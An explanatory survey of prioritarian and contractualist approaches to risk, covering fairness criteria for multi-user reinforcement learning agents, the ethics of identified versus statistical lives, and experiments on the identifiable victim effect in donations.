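The expected equivalent rule also satisfies state dominance, and it satisfies ex ante Pareto when everyone is equally well off in each possible outcome. But its verdict can depend on people the choice cannot affect. Suppose Carlie can have 50 for certain or an even chance of 20 or 81. If Dave will be at 50 regardless, the gamble lowers the expected equivalent from 50 to about 48.9. If Dave will instead be at 20 when the gamble would leave Carlie at 20, and at 81 when it would leave her at 81, the gamble raises the expected equivalent from about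 48.9 to 50.5. Carlie's choice doesn't affect Dave in either case. A prioritarian ranking of outcomes is separable, so concern for how people fare relative to each other enters only when this rule extends the ranking to prospects.

Rejecting Bernoulli's hypothesis can remove the conflict. If what is good for Carlie and for Dave under risk is the expected square root of their own well-being, a sure 50 is better for each of them than an even chance of 80 or 20. The ex post rule then satisfies both conditions. But the conflict with ex ante Pareto returns unless the curve that describes people's good under risk exactly matches the prioritarian function.

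### One person's risk and two people's claims

The philosophers Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009) argued in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others* that prioritarians overlook the difference between a risk to one person and a conflict between two people. In the encyclopedia's version of their example, Anandi is equally likely to develop a slight or a severe impairment, and her doctors must choose a treatment before they know which.

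| Treatment | Level if severe | Level if slight | Expected level | Ex post score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the severe impairment | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 2.323 |
| For the slight impairment | 2 | 10 | 6 | 2.288 |

The ex post rule favours treating Anandi for the severe impairment, although the other treatment gives her a higher expected level of well-being and nobody else's well-being is at stake. Otsuka and Voorhoeve, in *Equality versus Priority*, think a decision-maker could justify the other treatment to someone in her position, however things turned out. The decision-maker could say that they had weighed her possible gains and losses only in terms of her own interests, and had done the best they could for her with the information they had.

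Suppose that Bernard will certainly develop the severe impairment and Chimwala the slight one. Treating Bernard raises him from 2 to 4, and treating Chimwala raises her from 7 to 10. The possible outcomes, (4, 7) and (2, 10), have double the scores they have in Anandi's case. The ex post rule therefore requires treating Bernard if and only if it requires treating Anandi for the severe impairment. But nobody could tell Bernard that treating Chimwala was a good bet for him, because he never stood to gain from it. In their *Reply to Crisp*, Otsuka and Voorhoeve stress that this kind of justification cannot be given to people already known to face the severe impairment. The same contrast reappears in debates about identified lives.

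Critics often say that utilitarians treat separate people as if they were parts of one life. Otsuka and Voorhoeve make the opposite complaint, that the ex post rule treats one person's possible futures as if they belonged to different people. They also cite surveys in which respondents gave much more weight to the worst off when choosing between people than when choosing between one person's possible futures.

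The other two rules distinguish the cases. Both favour the treatment with the higher expected level for Anandi, and both favour treating Bernard. To choose between these rules, Otsuka and Voorhoeve consider a family with two children, each with an even chance of becoming disabled. In the city, a healthy child would be at 60 and a disabled one at 39. In the suburb, the levels would be 70 and 30. Each child's expected level is therefore 49.5 in the city and 50 in the suburb.

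If the parents know that exactly one child will be disabled, the ex ante rule still ranks the suburb above the city. The suburb gives the healthy child 10 more units and the disabled child 9 fewer, and Otsuka and Voorhoeve think choosing it is clearly wrong. If the children will either both be healthy or both be disabled, Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the suburb is right, since it gives each child better prospects and creates no inequality. With square roots, the expected equivalent rule matches their judgments in both cases. The city scores 48.9 and the suburb 47.9 when exactly one child will be disabled, and the city scores 49.5 and the suburb 50 when both children will have the same outcome.

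That rule has a flaw too, because it doesn't account for who bears the risk. Suppose Denise and Edmund would both be at 60 in the city, and moving to the suburb has an even chance of raising Denise to 74 or lowering one child to 50. If Denise bears both the chance and the risk, her expected level is 62 and Edmund stays at 60. If Denise has the chance of a gain and Edmund bears the risk of a loss, their expected levels are 67 and 55. The second arrangement seems harder to justify to Edmund, but the expected equivalent is the same because the possible outcomes contain the same pairs of levels, 74 and 60 or 60 and 50. Otsuka and Voorhoeve conclude that egalitarians should care about inequality in people's expected levels as well as in their final levels.

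### How prioritarians reply

Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, denies that we should always do what is better in expectation for everyone. He imagines two strangers, Tom and Ted. One is very badly off and the other is very well off, but we don't know which is which. One act would raise the badly-off person from 10 to 20, and the other would raise the well-off person from 80 to 91. The second act gives each of them a higher expected level, 50.5 against 50. But we know it would actually be worse for the person at 10, and Parfit thinks it doesn't matter that we don't know whether this is Tom or Ted.

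This is a strong reply when people's fates are opposed, but it doesn't apply to Anandi, because she could gain without anyone else ending up worse off. Parfit also proposed a hybrid view that gives priority to people with low expected levels and to people with low final levels. This view can reduce the gap between what the rule recommends and what is prudent for Anandi, but may not close it. Otsuka and Voorhoeve add that, on this view, the reason to choose the city is equally strong whether the two children's fates are shared or opposed, since the expected levels and the expected priority-weighted levels are the same in both cases.

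Parfit's next case challenges the idea that shared fates involve no inequality. Tom and Ted are either both badly off or both well off, and most other people are at 50. An egalitarian who looks only at Tom and Ted has no reason to prefer helping them if they are badly off. But if the egalitarian considers everyone, Tom and Ted may be much worse off than most people, and helping them then would reduce inequality.

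Applying the expected equivalent rule confirms that the choice of population matters. For Tom and Ted alone, the act that helps them if they are badly off scores 50, and the other act scores 50.5. If we add 98 people at 50, the scores become about 49.9 and 49.8 respectively, so the ranking reverses. The same point applies to Anandi's case. The egalitarian's answer matches what is prudent for her as long as we ignore everyone else, as Otsuka and Voorhoeve explicitly do, but it need not match once we compare her with other people.

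Other prioritarians, such as the philosopher Andrew Williams, suggest applying priority weights only when people have competing claims, and otherwise maximizing each person's expected well-being. This gives the verdicts that Otsuka and Voorhoeve want for Anandi and for Bernard and Chimwala. However, the weight of a benefit then depends on whether someone else has a competing claim, so the view loses separability, one of the main attractions of prioritarianism.

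Nils Holtug defends giving priority to the worse off even within one life. If a child might end up badly off or well off, and would gain 5 units either way, he thinks the gain would matter more if the child ends up badly off. He also defends *factualism*, which ranks choices by the outcomes they will in fact produce. On that view, the right treatment for Anandi is the one for the impairment she will actually develop. This removes the difference between morality and prudence, but her doctors still need a separate way to decide what to do before they know which impairment that is.

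### Learning agents with several users

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. If it serves several users, its designers can give it a separate reward for each one and combine their total rewards, or returns, with a welfare function. Returns depend partly on chance, so the designers must decide whether to average before or after applying the function. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard names for the two criteria. The *scalarised expected return* applies the function to each user's average return, which is the ex ante approach. The *expected scalarised return* applies the function to the returns from each episode, or run of the task, and then averages the results, which is the ex post approach.

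*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) presents Welfare Q-Learning, an ex post method designed to maximize expected welfare. Fan and colleagues focus on the geometric mean of users' returns. They compare a policy that gives two users (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability to one that always gives each user slightly less than 0.5. The random policy's expected returns are (0.5, 0.5), so the ex ante criterion ranks it slightly higher. But its geometric mean is zero in every episode, and Fan and colleagues prefer the policy that always shares. Their objective is the expected equivalent rule, because the geometric mean is the equally distributed equivalent under a logarithmic g. Averaging the sum of logarithms instead would give the ex post prioritarian rule.

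*FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents an ex ante method that applies a concave function to each objective's expected return and maximizes the sum, using a fixed set of recorded data. The paper deals with competing objectives, but the formula is the same if each objective is a user's reward. With the logarithm, the implicit weight on each objective is one divided by its expected return, so objectives that do worse on average count for more. In a test with three goals, the policy that maximized the total favoured the nearest goal and scored 0.50 on a fairness index whose maximum is 1. FairDICE with the logarithm scored 0.996, although balanced average returns do not guarantee balance within any single episode.

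The choice also affects how hard it is to compute the best policy. Fan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best expected geometric mean in every case, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Their proof builds on the problem of allocating indivisible items among users, which is already hard, by treating each step as giving one item to one user. The ex ante version, which maximizes the geometric mean of expected returns, is easier when the policy can randomize, because a 30% chance of an item counts as 30% of its value, as if the item could be divided. An efficient algorithm can therefore find the best random policy.

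The ex ante criterion poses a different problem for methods that choose each action from local information. Ding and colleagues use a task in which a spaceship must make a delivery and return as quickly as possible, with at least an 88% chance of success. On the return leg, a direct route succeeds 90% of the time and a slower one always succeeds. The direct route meets the 88% requirement if the agent considers only that leg. But if the outward leg also had a 90% chance of success, taking the direct route home lowers the overall chance to 81%. When the agent chooses its route home, it therefore has to account for the chance that the outward leg could have failed, even though it succeeded.

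The choice of criterion depends partly on whether the agent will serve the same people again. Ding and colleagues recommend the ex post criterion when the result of each episode matters, as for a patient choosing a treatment, and the ex ante criterion when average results over many episodes matter, as for a commuter. In Fan and colleagues' example, the random policy will probably give each of the two users the good on about half the days if both return every day for a year, but one of them gets nothing if they come only once.

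## Should an identified life count for more than a statistical one?

In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a six-year-old girl who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that would keep her alive until Christmas. He predicted that the post office would be "swamped with nickels and dimes" for her. He thought few people would give money if they heard instead that, without a sales tax, hospitals in Massachusetts would deteriorate and slightly more patients would die. Schelling introduced the terms "identified life" for cases like the girl's and "statistical life" for cases like the patients'.

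*The normative significance of identifiability* (Żuradzki, 2018) connects this preference with the *rule of rescue*, the principle that we should rescue identified people whose lives are in imminent danger. Following the rule can lead to more deaths overall, because the same money might save more people through prevention. A similar preference affects attitudes to harm. Broome observed in 1978 that people object much more to a construction project that endangers a known person than to one that will almost certainly kill an unidentified person.

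A rescue and a safety measure may each save one life on average but distribute people's chances of survival very differently. They can therefore be equally good when judged by their outcomes (ex post) but not when judged by each person's prospects beforehand (ex ante).

### What "identified" can mean

People discussing identified lives often fail to distinguish four facts. A decision-maker may know a person's name. Something may already determine who will die, whether or not anyone knows who that is. The evidence may show that a particular person is at high risk. Or one person may bear a much higher risk than others, even if nobody has evidence of it.

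| Situation | Named | Already determined | Known to be at high risk | Concentrated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones is trapped in a mine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One miner is trapped, but nobody knows which | No | Yes | Only as "the trapped miner" | Yes |
| A drug will kill carriers of a gene, but nobody has tested for it | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A random accident will kill one of 100 workers on a list | Yes | No | No | No |

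The last row shows that names alone don't make lives identified in the relevant sense. The employer knows all 100 names but has no reason to single anyone out. Żuradzki doubts that a surname, an ID number or a genotype could give a public official any moral reason to prefer one person to another.

Żuradzki also divides unidentified people into three groups. Some victims become known afterwards, such as a patient who dies from a side effect. Others never become known, although there is a fact about who they are. In the third group of cases, there may be no such fact, for example about who would have died without a successful vaccination campaign. He reserves the term "statistical" for these cases.

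### What we can justify to each person

The most developed argument for giving identified lives extra weight comes from *contractualism*, the theory that an act is right if it follows principles that nobody could reasonably reject. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, people can object to a principle only on their own behalf, and several weak objections can't together outweigh a strong one. This explains why we should save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a headache.

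Contractualists disagree about how to apply this to risk. *Ex post contractualists* give an objection the full weight of the harm that somebody will end up suffering, while *ex ante contractualists* discount the harm by each person's probability of suffering it. Scanlon first defended the ex post version but later changed his mind, crediting the philosopher Johann Frick.

*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) describes Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they all receive one of three vaccines.

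- Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death.
- Vaccine 3 gives 999,000 children full health but fails for 1,000 known children with a particular genotype.

About 1,000 children die under either Vaccine 2 or Vaccine 3. Ex post contractualism implies that we should choose Vaccine 1 over both, because death is worse than a paralysed leg. Frick ranks Vaccine 2 first, Vaccine 1 second and Vaccine 3 last. Suppose that full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. Each child then has an expected value of 9.99 under Vaccine 2 and 8 under Vaccine 1, while the children with the genotype get 0 under Vaccine 3.

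Frick supports this by imagining a single child, Clara. If she were the only patient, someone who cared only about her interests would choose Vaccine 2. Vaccinating a million children amounts to making a million such choices, and the same justification applies to each child. An opponent has to explain why Clara, if she died, would have a stronger complaint because other children took the same gamble.

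The same reasoning favours identified lives. Suppose we can either rescue Jones, the trapped miner, or spend the money on reducing 100 other miners' risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% each. The safety measures would save two lives on average. But if we had to choose between rescuing Jones and reducing the risk for one colleague, Bob, we should clearly rescue Jones. Frick argues that none of the 100 miners has a stronger claim than Bob, and that their claims can't be added together, so we should still rescue Jones.

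Rüger points out that this gives Jones priority because he has the strongest claim. His being identified matters only because it lets us see this. Taken alone, the argument sets no limit on how many statistical lives we should give up. If there were 1,000 other miners, the safety measures would save 20 people on average, and Frick agrees that this would be too many to give up to rescue Jones. He concludes that contractualism describes only one kind of moral reason, and that the loss of well-being can outweigh that reason.

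### Sharing out chances of survival

One can also defend extra weight by treating a chance of survival as something people can have more or less of. The philosopher Norman Daniels considers a case in which Alice will certainly die without help, but if we help her, one of four other people will die. Each of the four still has a 75% chance of survival, so Alice is worse off than any of them. Daniels thinks this concentration of risk matters, but only enough to break a tie when the number of lives at stake is equal.

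Stefánsson, in *Identified Person "Bias" as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*, extends the prioritarian idea to chances of survival, so that a gain usually has more moral value the lower the person's chance was. In his example, the value of a chance is its square root. Raising a trapped miner's chance from 0% to 100% is then worth 1. Safety measures that raise 100 other miners' chances from 80% to 81% also save one life on average, but are worth only about 0.56. The rescue is therefore better, and would remain better if the safety measures saved slightly more than one life on average.

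Unlike Frick's argument, this gives a limit without a second principle. Raising ten million miners' chances of survival from 80% to 90% is worth more than 500,000 times as much as the rescue. The weight on the identified life also depends on how much danger everyone else is in. If the 100 miners' chances rose from 40% to 41%, the gain would be about 0.79 instead of 0.56. Stefánsson considers this an advantage, because it implies that countries with high death rates should give up fewer statistical lives for rescues.

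The ex ante prioritarian rule has a similar structure, but it applies to expected well-being in general. Suppose survival gives a person a well-being level of 100 and death gives 0, and the prioritarian function is the square root. The table shows the loss from one expected death as more people share the risk equally.

| People sharing the risk | Each person's expected level | Ex ante loss | Ex post loss |
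|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 50 | 5.86 | 10 |
| 10 | 90 | 5.13 | 10 |
| 100 | 99 | 5.01 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9999 | 5.00 | 10 |

Under the ex ante rule, a certain death lowers one person's term from 10 to 0. When many people share the risk, each person's expected well-being stays close to 100, where losing one unit lowers the square root by about 1/20. The 100 units of expected loss therefore lower the total by 5, so one certain death is as bad as two expected deaths spread thinly over a large population. The ex post rule uses the actual well-being of whoever dies, so the loss is 10 in both cases.

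The two-to-one ratio depends heavily on these assumptions. If we measure well-being over whole lives and someone who dies now has already reached 36, a certain death lowers total value by 4 and a death whose risk is spread thinly over many people lowers it by 3.2, a ratio of only 1.25. If we use the logarithm and set death at 0, a certain death is infinitely bad and outweighs any number of thinly spread ones. A prioritarian who wants to give identified lives modest extra weight therefore has to choose both the function and death's level carefully.

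Treating chances as goods also faces a basic objection. The philosopher Caspar Hare asks why the relevant good isn't living itself, since someone who dies is not significantly better off for having had a high chance of survival. Stefánsson replies that a chance can be good for a person even if the good outcome never comes about. Someone who rejects this substantial claim about well-being has less reason to care how chances are distributed when the number of deaths is the same.

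### Treating HIV or preventing it

The question matters for how to spend limited money on HIV in Africa. Treatment helps people who are already ill, while prevention helps people whom nobody can yet identify. According to Żuradzki, the bioethicists Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler argued in 2009 that prevention was the more effective use of a limited budget and that statistical lives are "just as real" as identified ones. Frick replied that concentrating on prevention would be unfair, even if it saved more lives, partly because the people who are sick now are identified.

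Suppose a budget could save 100 patients or prevent 150 deaths spread thinly over a large population. At the two-to-one rate, the patients count for 1,000 and the 150 deaths for 750, so the ex ante rule favours treatment, while the ex post rule favours prevention by 1,500 to 1,000. If prevention could avert 250 deaths, both rules would favour it. Even someone who accepts extra weight for identified lives still needs to know how much more effective prevention is. The square root also overstates the case for treatment if many people in the population already face other serious risks, because their expected levels are well below 100.

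The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières challenged how researchers had framed the choice, arguing that antiretroviral treatment also supports prevention, that prices and resources are not fixed, and that the issue is not one of "lives today over lives tomorrow". If treating a patient also prevents infections, treatment also benefits statistical people, and the conflict is smaller than a comparison of separate programmes suggests.

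A commitment to existing patients can also be a reason to favour treatment, even if identified lives don't count for more. The Center for Global Development, a research institute, describes a proposal by the researchers Bongaarts and Over to direct money to the most cost-effective measures, including HIV prevention and childhood immunization, while continuing to support people already receiving treatment. Stopping someone's treatment may break a promise, but this reason would not apply to an identified patient who has yet to start treatment, so it can't justify a general preference for identified lives.

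### Hidden numbers and other objections

Fairness in distributing chances can count against the identified person. In one of Żuradzki's examples, five men will die if we do nothing. We can either save one of them, Anthony, for certain or save one of the other four at random. If we value each person's chance of survival by its square root, saving Anthony is worth 1, because his chance rises from 0 to 1. Choosing at random gives each of the other four a 25% chance, which is worth 4 × 0.5 = 2 in total.

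Stefánsson accepts an extreme version of this, in which giving a million doomed people a one-in-a-million chance each scores better than saving one doomed person for certain, although it has a 37% chance of saving nobody. He replies that the usual preference for identified lives concerns people known to be at high risk, and in this case everyone is. That answers the charge of inconsistency, but the verdict is hard to accept, because if each person's chance is valued at its square root, the tiny chances are together worth 1,000 times as much as the certain rescue.

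Rüger objects to Frick that ex ante contractualism permits adding up harms across people, which contractualists set out to avoid. In his example, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. We must let him shoot either at the one box made of ordinary glass, which would kill the person inside, or at the 25 boxes made of stronger glass, which would disfigure the people inside and lower each person's well-being from 10 to 9.5. If we can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualism requires us to save her, because nobody else faces nearly so great a harm.

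Now suppose the boxes are opaque and each hostage is equally likely to be in the ordinary one. Each has an expected level of 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Ex ante contractualism therefore implies that we should let the person in the ordinary box die. With only 16 hostages, the figures would be 9.38 and 9.53, and it would imply that we should save that person. Adding ten hostages reverses the conclusion, although it doesn't change how harmful death or disfigurement is.

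Frick calls this "counting the numbers without aggregating". The number of hostages affects each person's own prospects, so every hostage would have a selfish reason to choose shooting at the ordinary box. This describes his view fairly but doesn't answer the objection. Contractualism was supposed to protect a person from having to die so that many others could avoid a much smaller harm, and that protection disappears when the boxes become opaque.

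Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, describes a related worry about rules that are in everyone's interest beforehand. A rule might select a few people at random for painful and dangerous medical experiments. If the research benefited everyone else enough, the rule would improve each person's prospects, but using unwilling people in this way seems clearly wrong.

Frick answers with the *decomposition test*, under which we must be able to justify each stage of a policy given the risks people face at that stage. The experiments fail because the lottery has already picked the victims by the time they begin, and nobody can tell a victim that the next step is a good bet for them. Vaccine 2 passes because no stage requires harming a known child. The test explains why giving people equal chances earlier doesn't excuse what we later do to an identified person. But it doesn't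 help with the opaque boxes, where we don't learn who is in danger before we choose.

*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* raises a different problem for ex ante contractualism. We usually think that people harmed by useful but risky activities should be compensated. But if an activity was in everyone's interest beforehand and its risks were justified to everyone, ex ante contractualism has difficulty explaining why the people eventually harmed are owed anything.

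### Eight hundred against one

Even if identified lives deserve some priority, that priority can't be unlimited. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis, 2024) describes a case in which eight million New Yorkers will enter a lottery that kills 800 of them at random. We can save either those 800 or Ted, a Californian who will otherwise die. On the standard ex ante view, we should save Ted, because his certain death is worse than any one New Yorker's one-in-ten-thousand risk. Francis considers this clearly wrong. Frick appeals to well-being as an additional reason, but Francis is not persuaded. He argues that if a theory of well-being gave the right answer here without letting many headaches outweigh a death, it could be used without the ex ante view.

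Francis also rejects the ex post view. Suppose 99 million people, including Bill, each hold one ticket in a lottery with 100 million tickets, and anyone whose number comes up will die. We can either stop the lottery or spare 99 million other people a broken finger. If Bill were the only entrant, his tiny risk wouldn't be a reason to ignore the broken fingers. Francis thinks Bill's claim can't become stronger just because other people enter. Like Frick's argument about Clara, this challenges anyone who bases a strong claim on the near-certainty that *somebody* will die.

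Francis's own proposal is a form of *partial aggregation*, the view that many moderately serious harms can outweigh a graver one but trivial harms cannot. He separates three things that the strength of a claim might affect. A small risk of death adds only a little to the total, in proportion to its probability. It can still be weighed against someone else's certain death, because the harm is just as serious. But it is too small to stop other people's claims about lesser harms from counting.

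This proposal favours the 800 New Yorkers over Ted and gives no priority to identified lives when the choice is between deaths. Identification still matters when the alternative is a lesser harm. No number of migraines can outweigh Ted's certain death, but enough of them could outweigh the death of a random Californian, because each Californian's risk is tiny. The philosopher Joe Horton finds it bizarre that trivial harms could outweigh a statistical death but never an identified one.

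Francis defends the difference with the example of in-flight entertainment. He estimates very roughly that air pollution from making the systems could cause 100 to 330 deaths a year, yet few people think that we obviously have to stop making them. If production instead leaked a chemical that was certain to kill several known people with a rare allergy, a ban would seem much more plausible. The example shows that many people's intuitions distinguish the cases, but not that they should, since we may find it easier to ignore deaths that we can't trace.

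Hare and Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, offer narrower defences of giving priority to identified people. Hare's applies only when there is no fact about which statistical person we would save. Rescuing Alice, the identified person, then greatly benefits her, whereas helping the other four, who are statistical people, only raises each one's chance of survival from 75% to 100%. He thinks we should concentrate good effects on one person, other things being equal, but also says we have a stronger duty to help two statistical people than one identified person. Żuradzki objects that the distinction is arbitrary because it could make the choice of vaccine depend on whether the vaccine fails through an indeterminate process or because of a gene.

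Zameska argues from ex post contractualism, using a case in which we must either aim a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at a person and pull the trigger, or destroy an opaque box that has a one-in-six chance of containing somebody. The probability of a death is the same. But if the box is empty, we could not justify endangering the person in front of us for anyone else's sake, so Zameska thinks we should destroy the box. This argument gives identified people priority only when we are unsure whether the other victims exist, so it gives Jones no priority over future miners if we know that some of them will die.

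### A test that reveals five names

Suppose that a hazard will kill exactly five of a million people, and that a hospital has three patients who will certainly die without treatment. We can afford to remove the hazard or treat the patients, but not both. With square roots and levels of 100 and 0 as before, the patients' deaths count as a loss of 30 under the ex ante rule. The five other deaths count as a loss of 25, because a million people share the risk. Under this rule, we should therefore treat the patients.

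A test then reveals which five people will die. Their deaths now count as 50, so the rule requires us to remove the hazard. Nobody's health has changed, and the same people will die under each option as before, so only our information is different. Under the ex post rule, the comparison would have been 50 with 30 all along, so it would have required removal even before the test.

Frick's verdict can change in the same way. Before the test, even one patient has a stronger claim than any of the million. Afterwards, the five have claims as strong as the patients', and they outnumber the patients. He also thinks that if the test is "simple and costless", we can't use our ignorance as an excuse, but if it is extremely expensive, we may treat everyone as facing the same small risk. Żuradzki objects that the right decision then depends on the state of technology, and perhaps on how willing officials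 are to find out whom their policies will kill.

The ex ante rule can even make ignorance look valuable. If we can't remove the hazard, reading the test results raises the loss from 25 to 50, as if two and a half more people were certain to die. A defender could say that we should use the rule only to choose between policies, not to decide whether to learn something. But the results can affect which policy we choose, so the two questions are hard to separate.

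Stefánsson avoids this by basing the value on objective chances, which don't depend on what anyone knows. Steuwer's *One-by-One* (2020) likewise defends a contractualist view on which only objective risk can discount a person's complaint. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, the article based on that part of the thesis, argues that the usual ex ante and ex post views both fail to distinguish between kinds of risk. The deciding factor on this approach is whether a gene has already settled who will die or a random process has yet to do so. The table gives the loss from the five deaths under each approach, including a case in which an oracle names the victims of a random process in advance.

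| What decides who dies | Do we know the names? | Ex post | Ex ante, using our evidence | Ex ante, using objective chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gene they already have | No | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| A gene they already have | Yes | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A random process still to come | No | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| A random process still to come | Yes, from an oracle | 50 | 50 | 25 |

In the evidence column, the extra weight depends on what the decision-maker knows. In the last column, it depends on how risk is distributed, and in the ex post column there is no extra weight. Many people drawn to the rule of rescue probably haven't decided whether the extra weight should depend on knowledge or on the distribution of risk, because a trapped miner is both known to us and in far greater danger than anyone else.

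Objective chances have drawbacks too. Some philosophers hold that in a deterministic world every objective chance is 0 or 1. If they are right and our world is deterministic, every entry in the last column would be 50, the same as under the ex post rule. Stefánsson therefore relies on a theory that allows a coin toss to have an objective chance of one half even in a deterministic world. He also has to accept that a vaccine that kills a random child is better than one that kills a child with a known mutation, even if an oracle has told us who the random victim will be.

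The bioethicist Nir Eyal tests the point with the example of a streetlamp left on during an air raid. Paying to turn it off would protect the house beside it, but the bombs would fall on another house instead. Stefánsson concludes that there is a moral reason to pay, because the residents of the lit house would otherwise bear most of the danger. Eyal doubts that moving a danger without reducing it is worth a considerable cost, and it is hard to see how the money would benefit the city as a whole.

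Even when the extra weight depends on how risk is distributed, it need not be a distribution-level value in the strict sense. Stefánsson's formula adds up one term for each person, and each term depends only on that person's own chance, so it fails the strict test, as prioritarianism does. He rejects the egalitarian alternative, on which a low chance matters because other people's chances are higher. That view would pass the test but violate separability.

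## Do people and AI models give more to identified victims?

In 1987, rescuers spent 58 hours freeing eighteen-month-old Jessica McClure from a well in Texas, and the public sent her family more than $700,000. That money might have saved hundreds of children if spent on preventive health care. Psychologists call the tendency to give more to victims like Jessica the *identifiable victim effect*. The case for giving identified lives extra weight rests partly on the fact that so many people seem to react this way, so it matters how common the reaction is and what causes it.

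### Four possible causes

Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”*, listed four differences between a child like Jessica and a statistical victim.

- *Vividness*: we see her picture and hear from her parents.
- *Certainty*: she will die unless someone acts, whereas a statistical death is only probable.
- *Proportion of the reference group*: the reference group is the set of people among whom we count the victims. Jessica is a group of one, so rescuing her saves all of it.
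- *Timing*: we decide after the accident (ex post) instead of before it (ex ante), when questions of blame and responsibility are harder to ignore.

In the first study, 127 people read pairs of scenarios, each designed to test one cause. The vividness pair described an injured driver either as "a person" or as a young secretary on her way to see her parents. In the certainty pair, yogurt would either kill exactly ten of about 1,000 customers or give each of them a 1% chance of dying. The proportion pair described a safety programme that would save 25 lives, either out of the 50,000 people who die on American roads each year or out of the 25 who die at one interchange. In the timing pair, a pesticide had either already poisoned someone or was about to.

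Some people rated the scenarios separately, without knowing what the experiment varied, and others compared each pair directly. Jenni and Loewenstein reasoned that people endorsed a preference if they kept it in a direct comparison. The table shows how many people favoured each scenario, leaving out those who thought the two equally important.

| Possible cause | Separate ratings: as predicted | Separate ratings: opposite | Direct comparison: as predicted | Direct comparison: opposite |
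|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vividness | 8 | 13 | 4 | 1 |
| Certainty | 26 | 6 | 11 | 8 |
| Proportion | 44 | 13 | 21 | 3 |
| Timing | 12 | 24 | 7 | 9 |

Only proportion had a clear effect in both conditions. Certainty mattered in the separate ratings, but the preference largely disappeared when people saw what they were choosing between. Timing also mattered in the separate ratings, but in the opposite direction, because people thought preventing the poisoning was more important than treating it. A second study, with 121 visitors to Pittsburgh airport, found no significant effect of vividness, certainty or timing. People gave a pedestrian overpass higher priority when told it would save two of the four people killed at an intersection than when told it would save two of the 1,700 killed on Pennsylvania's roads, although this result fell just short of statistical significance. *Seven (weak and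 strong) helping effects systematically tested* (Erlandsson, 2021), a later set of ten studies with 9,187 people, also found that the proportion rescued was the easiest feature to evaluate when people saw one project at a time.

The experiments didn't test whether the proportion effect reflects concern for people who bear concentrated risks, as it appears to. Their reference groups consisted of people who died, not people who were exposed to the danger. Describing the same two pedestrians as "2 of 4" or "2 of 1,700" doesn't change anyone's risk. People may have been responding to how much of the problem the overpass would solve. Jenni and Loewenstein also acknowledge that saving 25 out of 25 may have sounded more effective or believable.

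### Experiments with donations

Loewenstein later doubted that proportion was the whole explanation. *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) varied only whether the victim had already been chosen. In a laboratory game, students received $10 each, and half of them lost it by drawing a card. Those who kept their money could share it with one of the losers, whom they knew only by a number. They gave an average of $3.42 if they had already drawn the loser's number and $2.12 if they were about to draw it.

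A field experiment used a real appeal from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds homes. The researchers paid 234 people in Pittsburgh $5 each for completing a survey, then gave them a letter describing four families that needed a house. People donated an average of $2.93 if the letter said the charity had already chosen a family and $2.33 if it said the charity would choose one. Neither letter revealed which family. A separate group of 42 students thought the two appeals equally trustworthy and expected equally needy families to benefit, so the wording probably didn't change donors' opinion of the charity.

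In the best-known experiments, reported in *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid people $5 to complete a survey and gave them a chance to donate to Save the Children. One appeal showed a picture and short description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and the other gave statistics about hunger affecting millions of Africans. In the first study, with 121 people, donors gave $2.83 after reading about Rokia and $1.17 after reading the statistics. This gap can't be attributed to identification alone, because the appeals also differed in the number of victims, where the money would go, and whether readers could picture anyone.

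Half the participants first read a short lesson about the identifiable victim effect. They gave Rokia only $1.36, while donations to statistical victims hardly changed, at $1.26. In another study, adding the statistics to Rokia's story similarly reduced donations from $2.38 to $1.43. In the last study, people who had just answered questions about their feelings gave Rokia more than people who had just done arithmetic, but the exercise did not significantly change donations to statistical victims. Small and colleagues concluded that deliberation weakens sympathy for an identified victim without creating sympathy for statistical victims.

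*The "Identified Victim" Effect* (Kogut and Ritov, 2005) tested the effects of identifying victims and of varying their number separately. The study told 247 Israeli students about either one sick child or eight, who would die without a drug costing 1.5 million shekels in total. Students who saw a single child's name, age and picture said they would give 84 shekels on average, compared with 47 for those who saw none of these. For the group of eight, the averages were 43 shekels with these details and 44 without. Identification seemed to matter only for a single victim. A second study, with 112 students, found the same pattern, and students also reported the most distress when they saw one identified child.

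These first two studies asked about imaginary donations. In a third, 78 students could give real money, and they gave an average of 6.37 shekels to one identified child and 3.22 to a group of eight. Because all the children were identified, this study shows a preference for one victim over a group, but it doesn't test whether people give more to identified victims than to unidentified ones.

### Larger samples, smaller effects

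Researchers often compare experiments that use different currencies and scales by using *Cohen's d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. For the first study about Rokia, d is nearly 0.9. Lee and Feeley (*The identifiable victim effect*, 2016) combined 41 results and found an average correlation of only 0.05, which corresponds to a d of about 0.10. The effect was most reliable when the request was for money and the victim was a single child in poverty, shown in a photograph, who bore little responsibility for the need.

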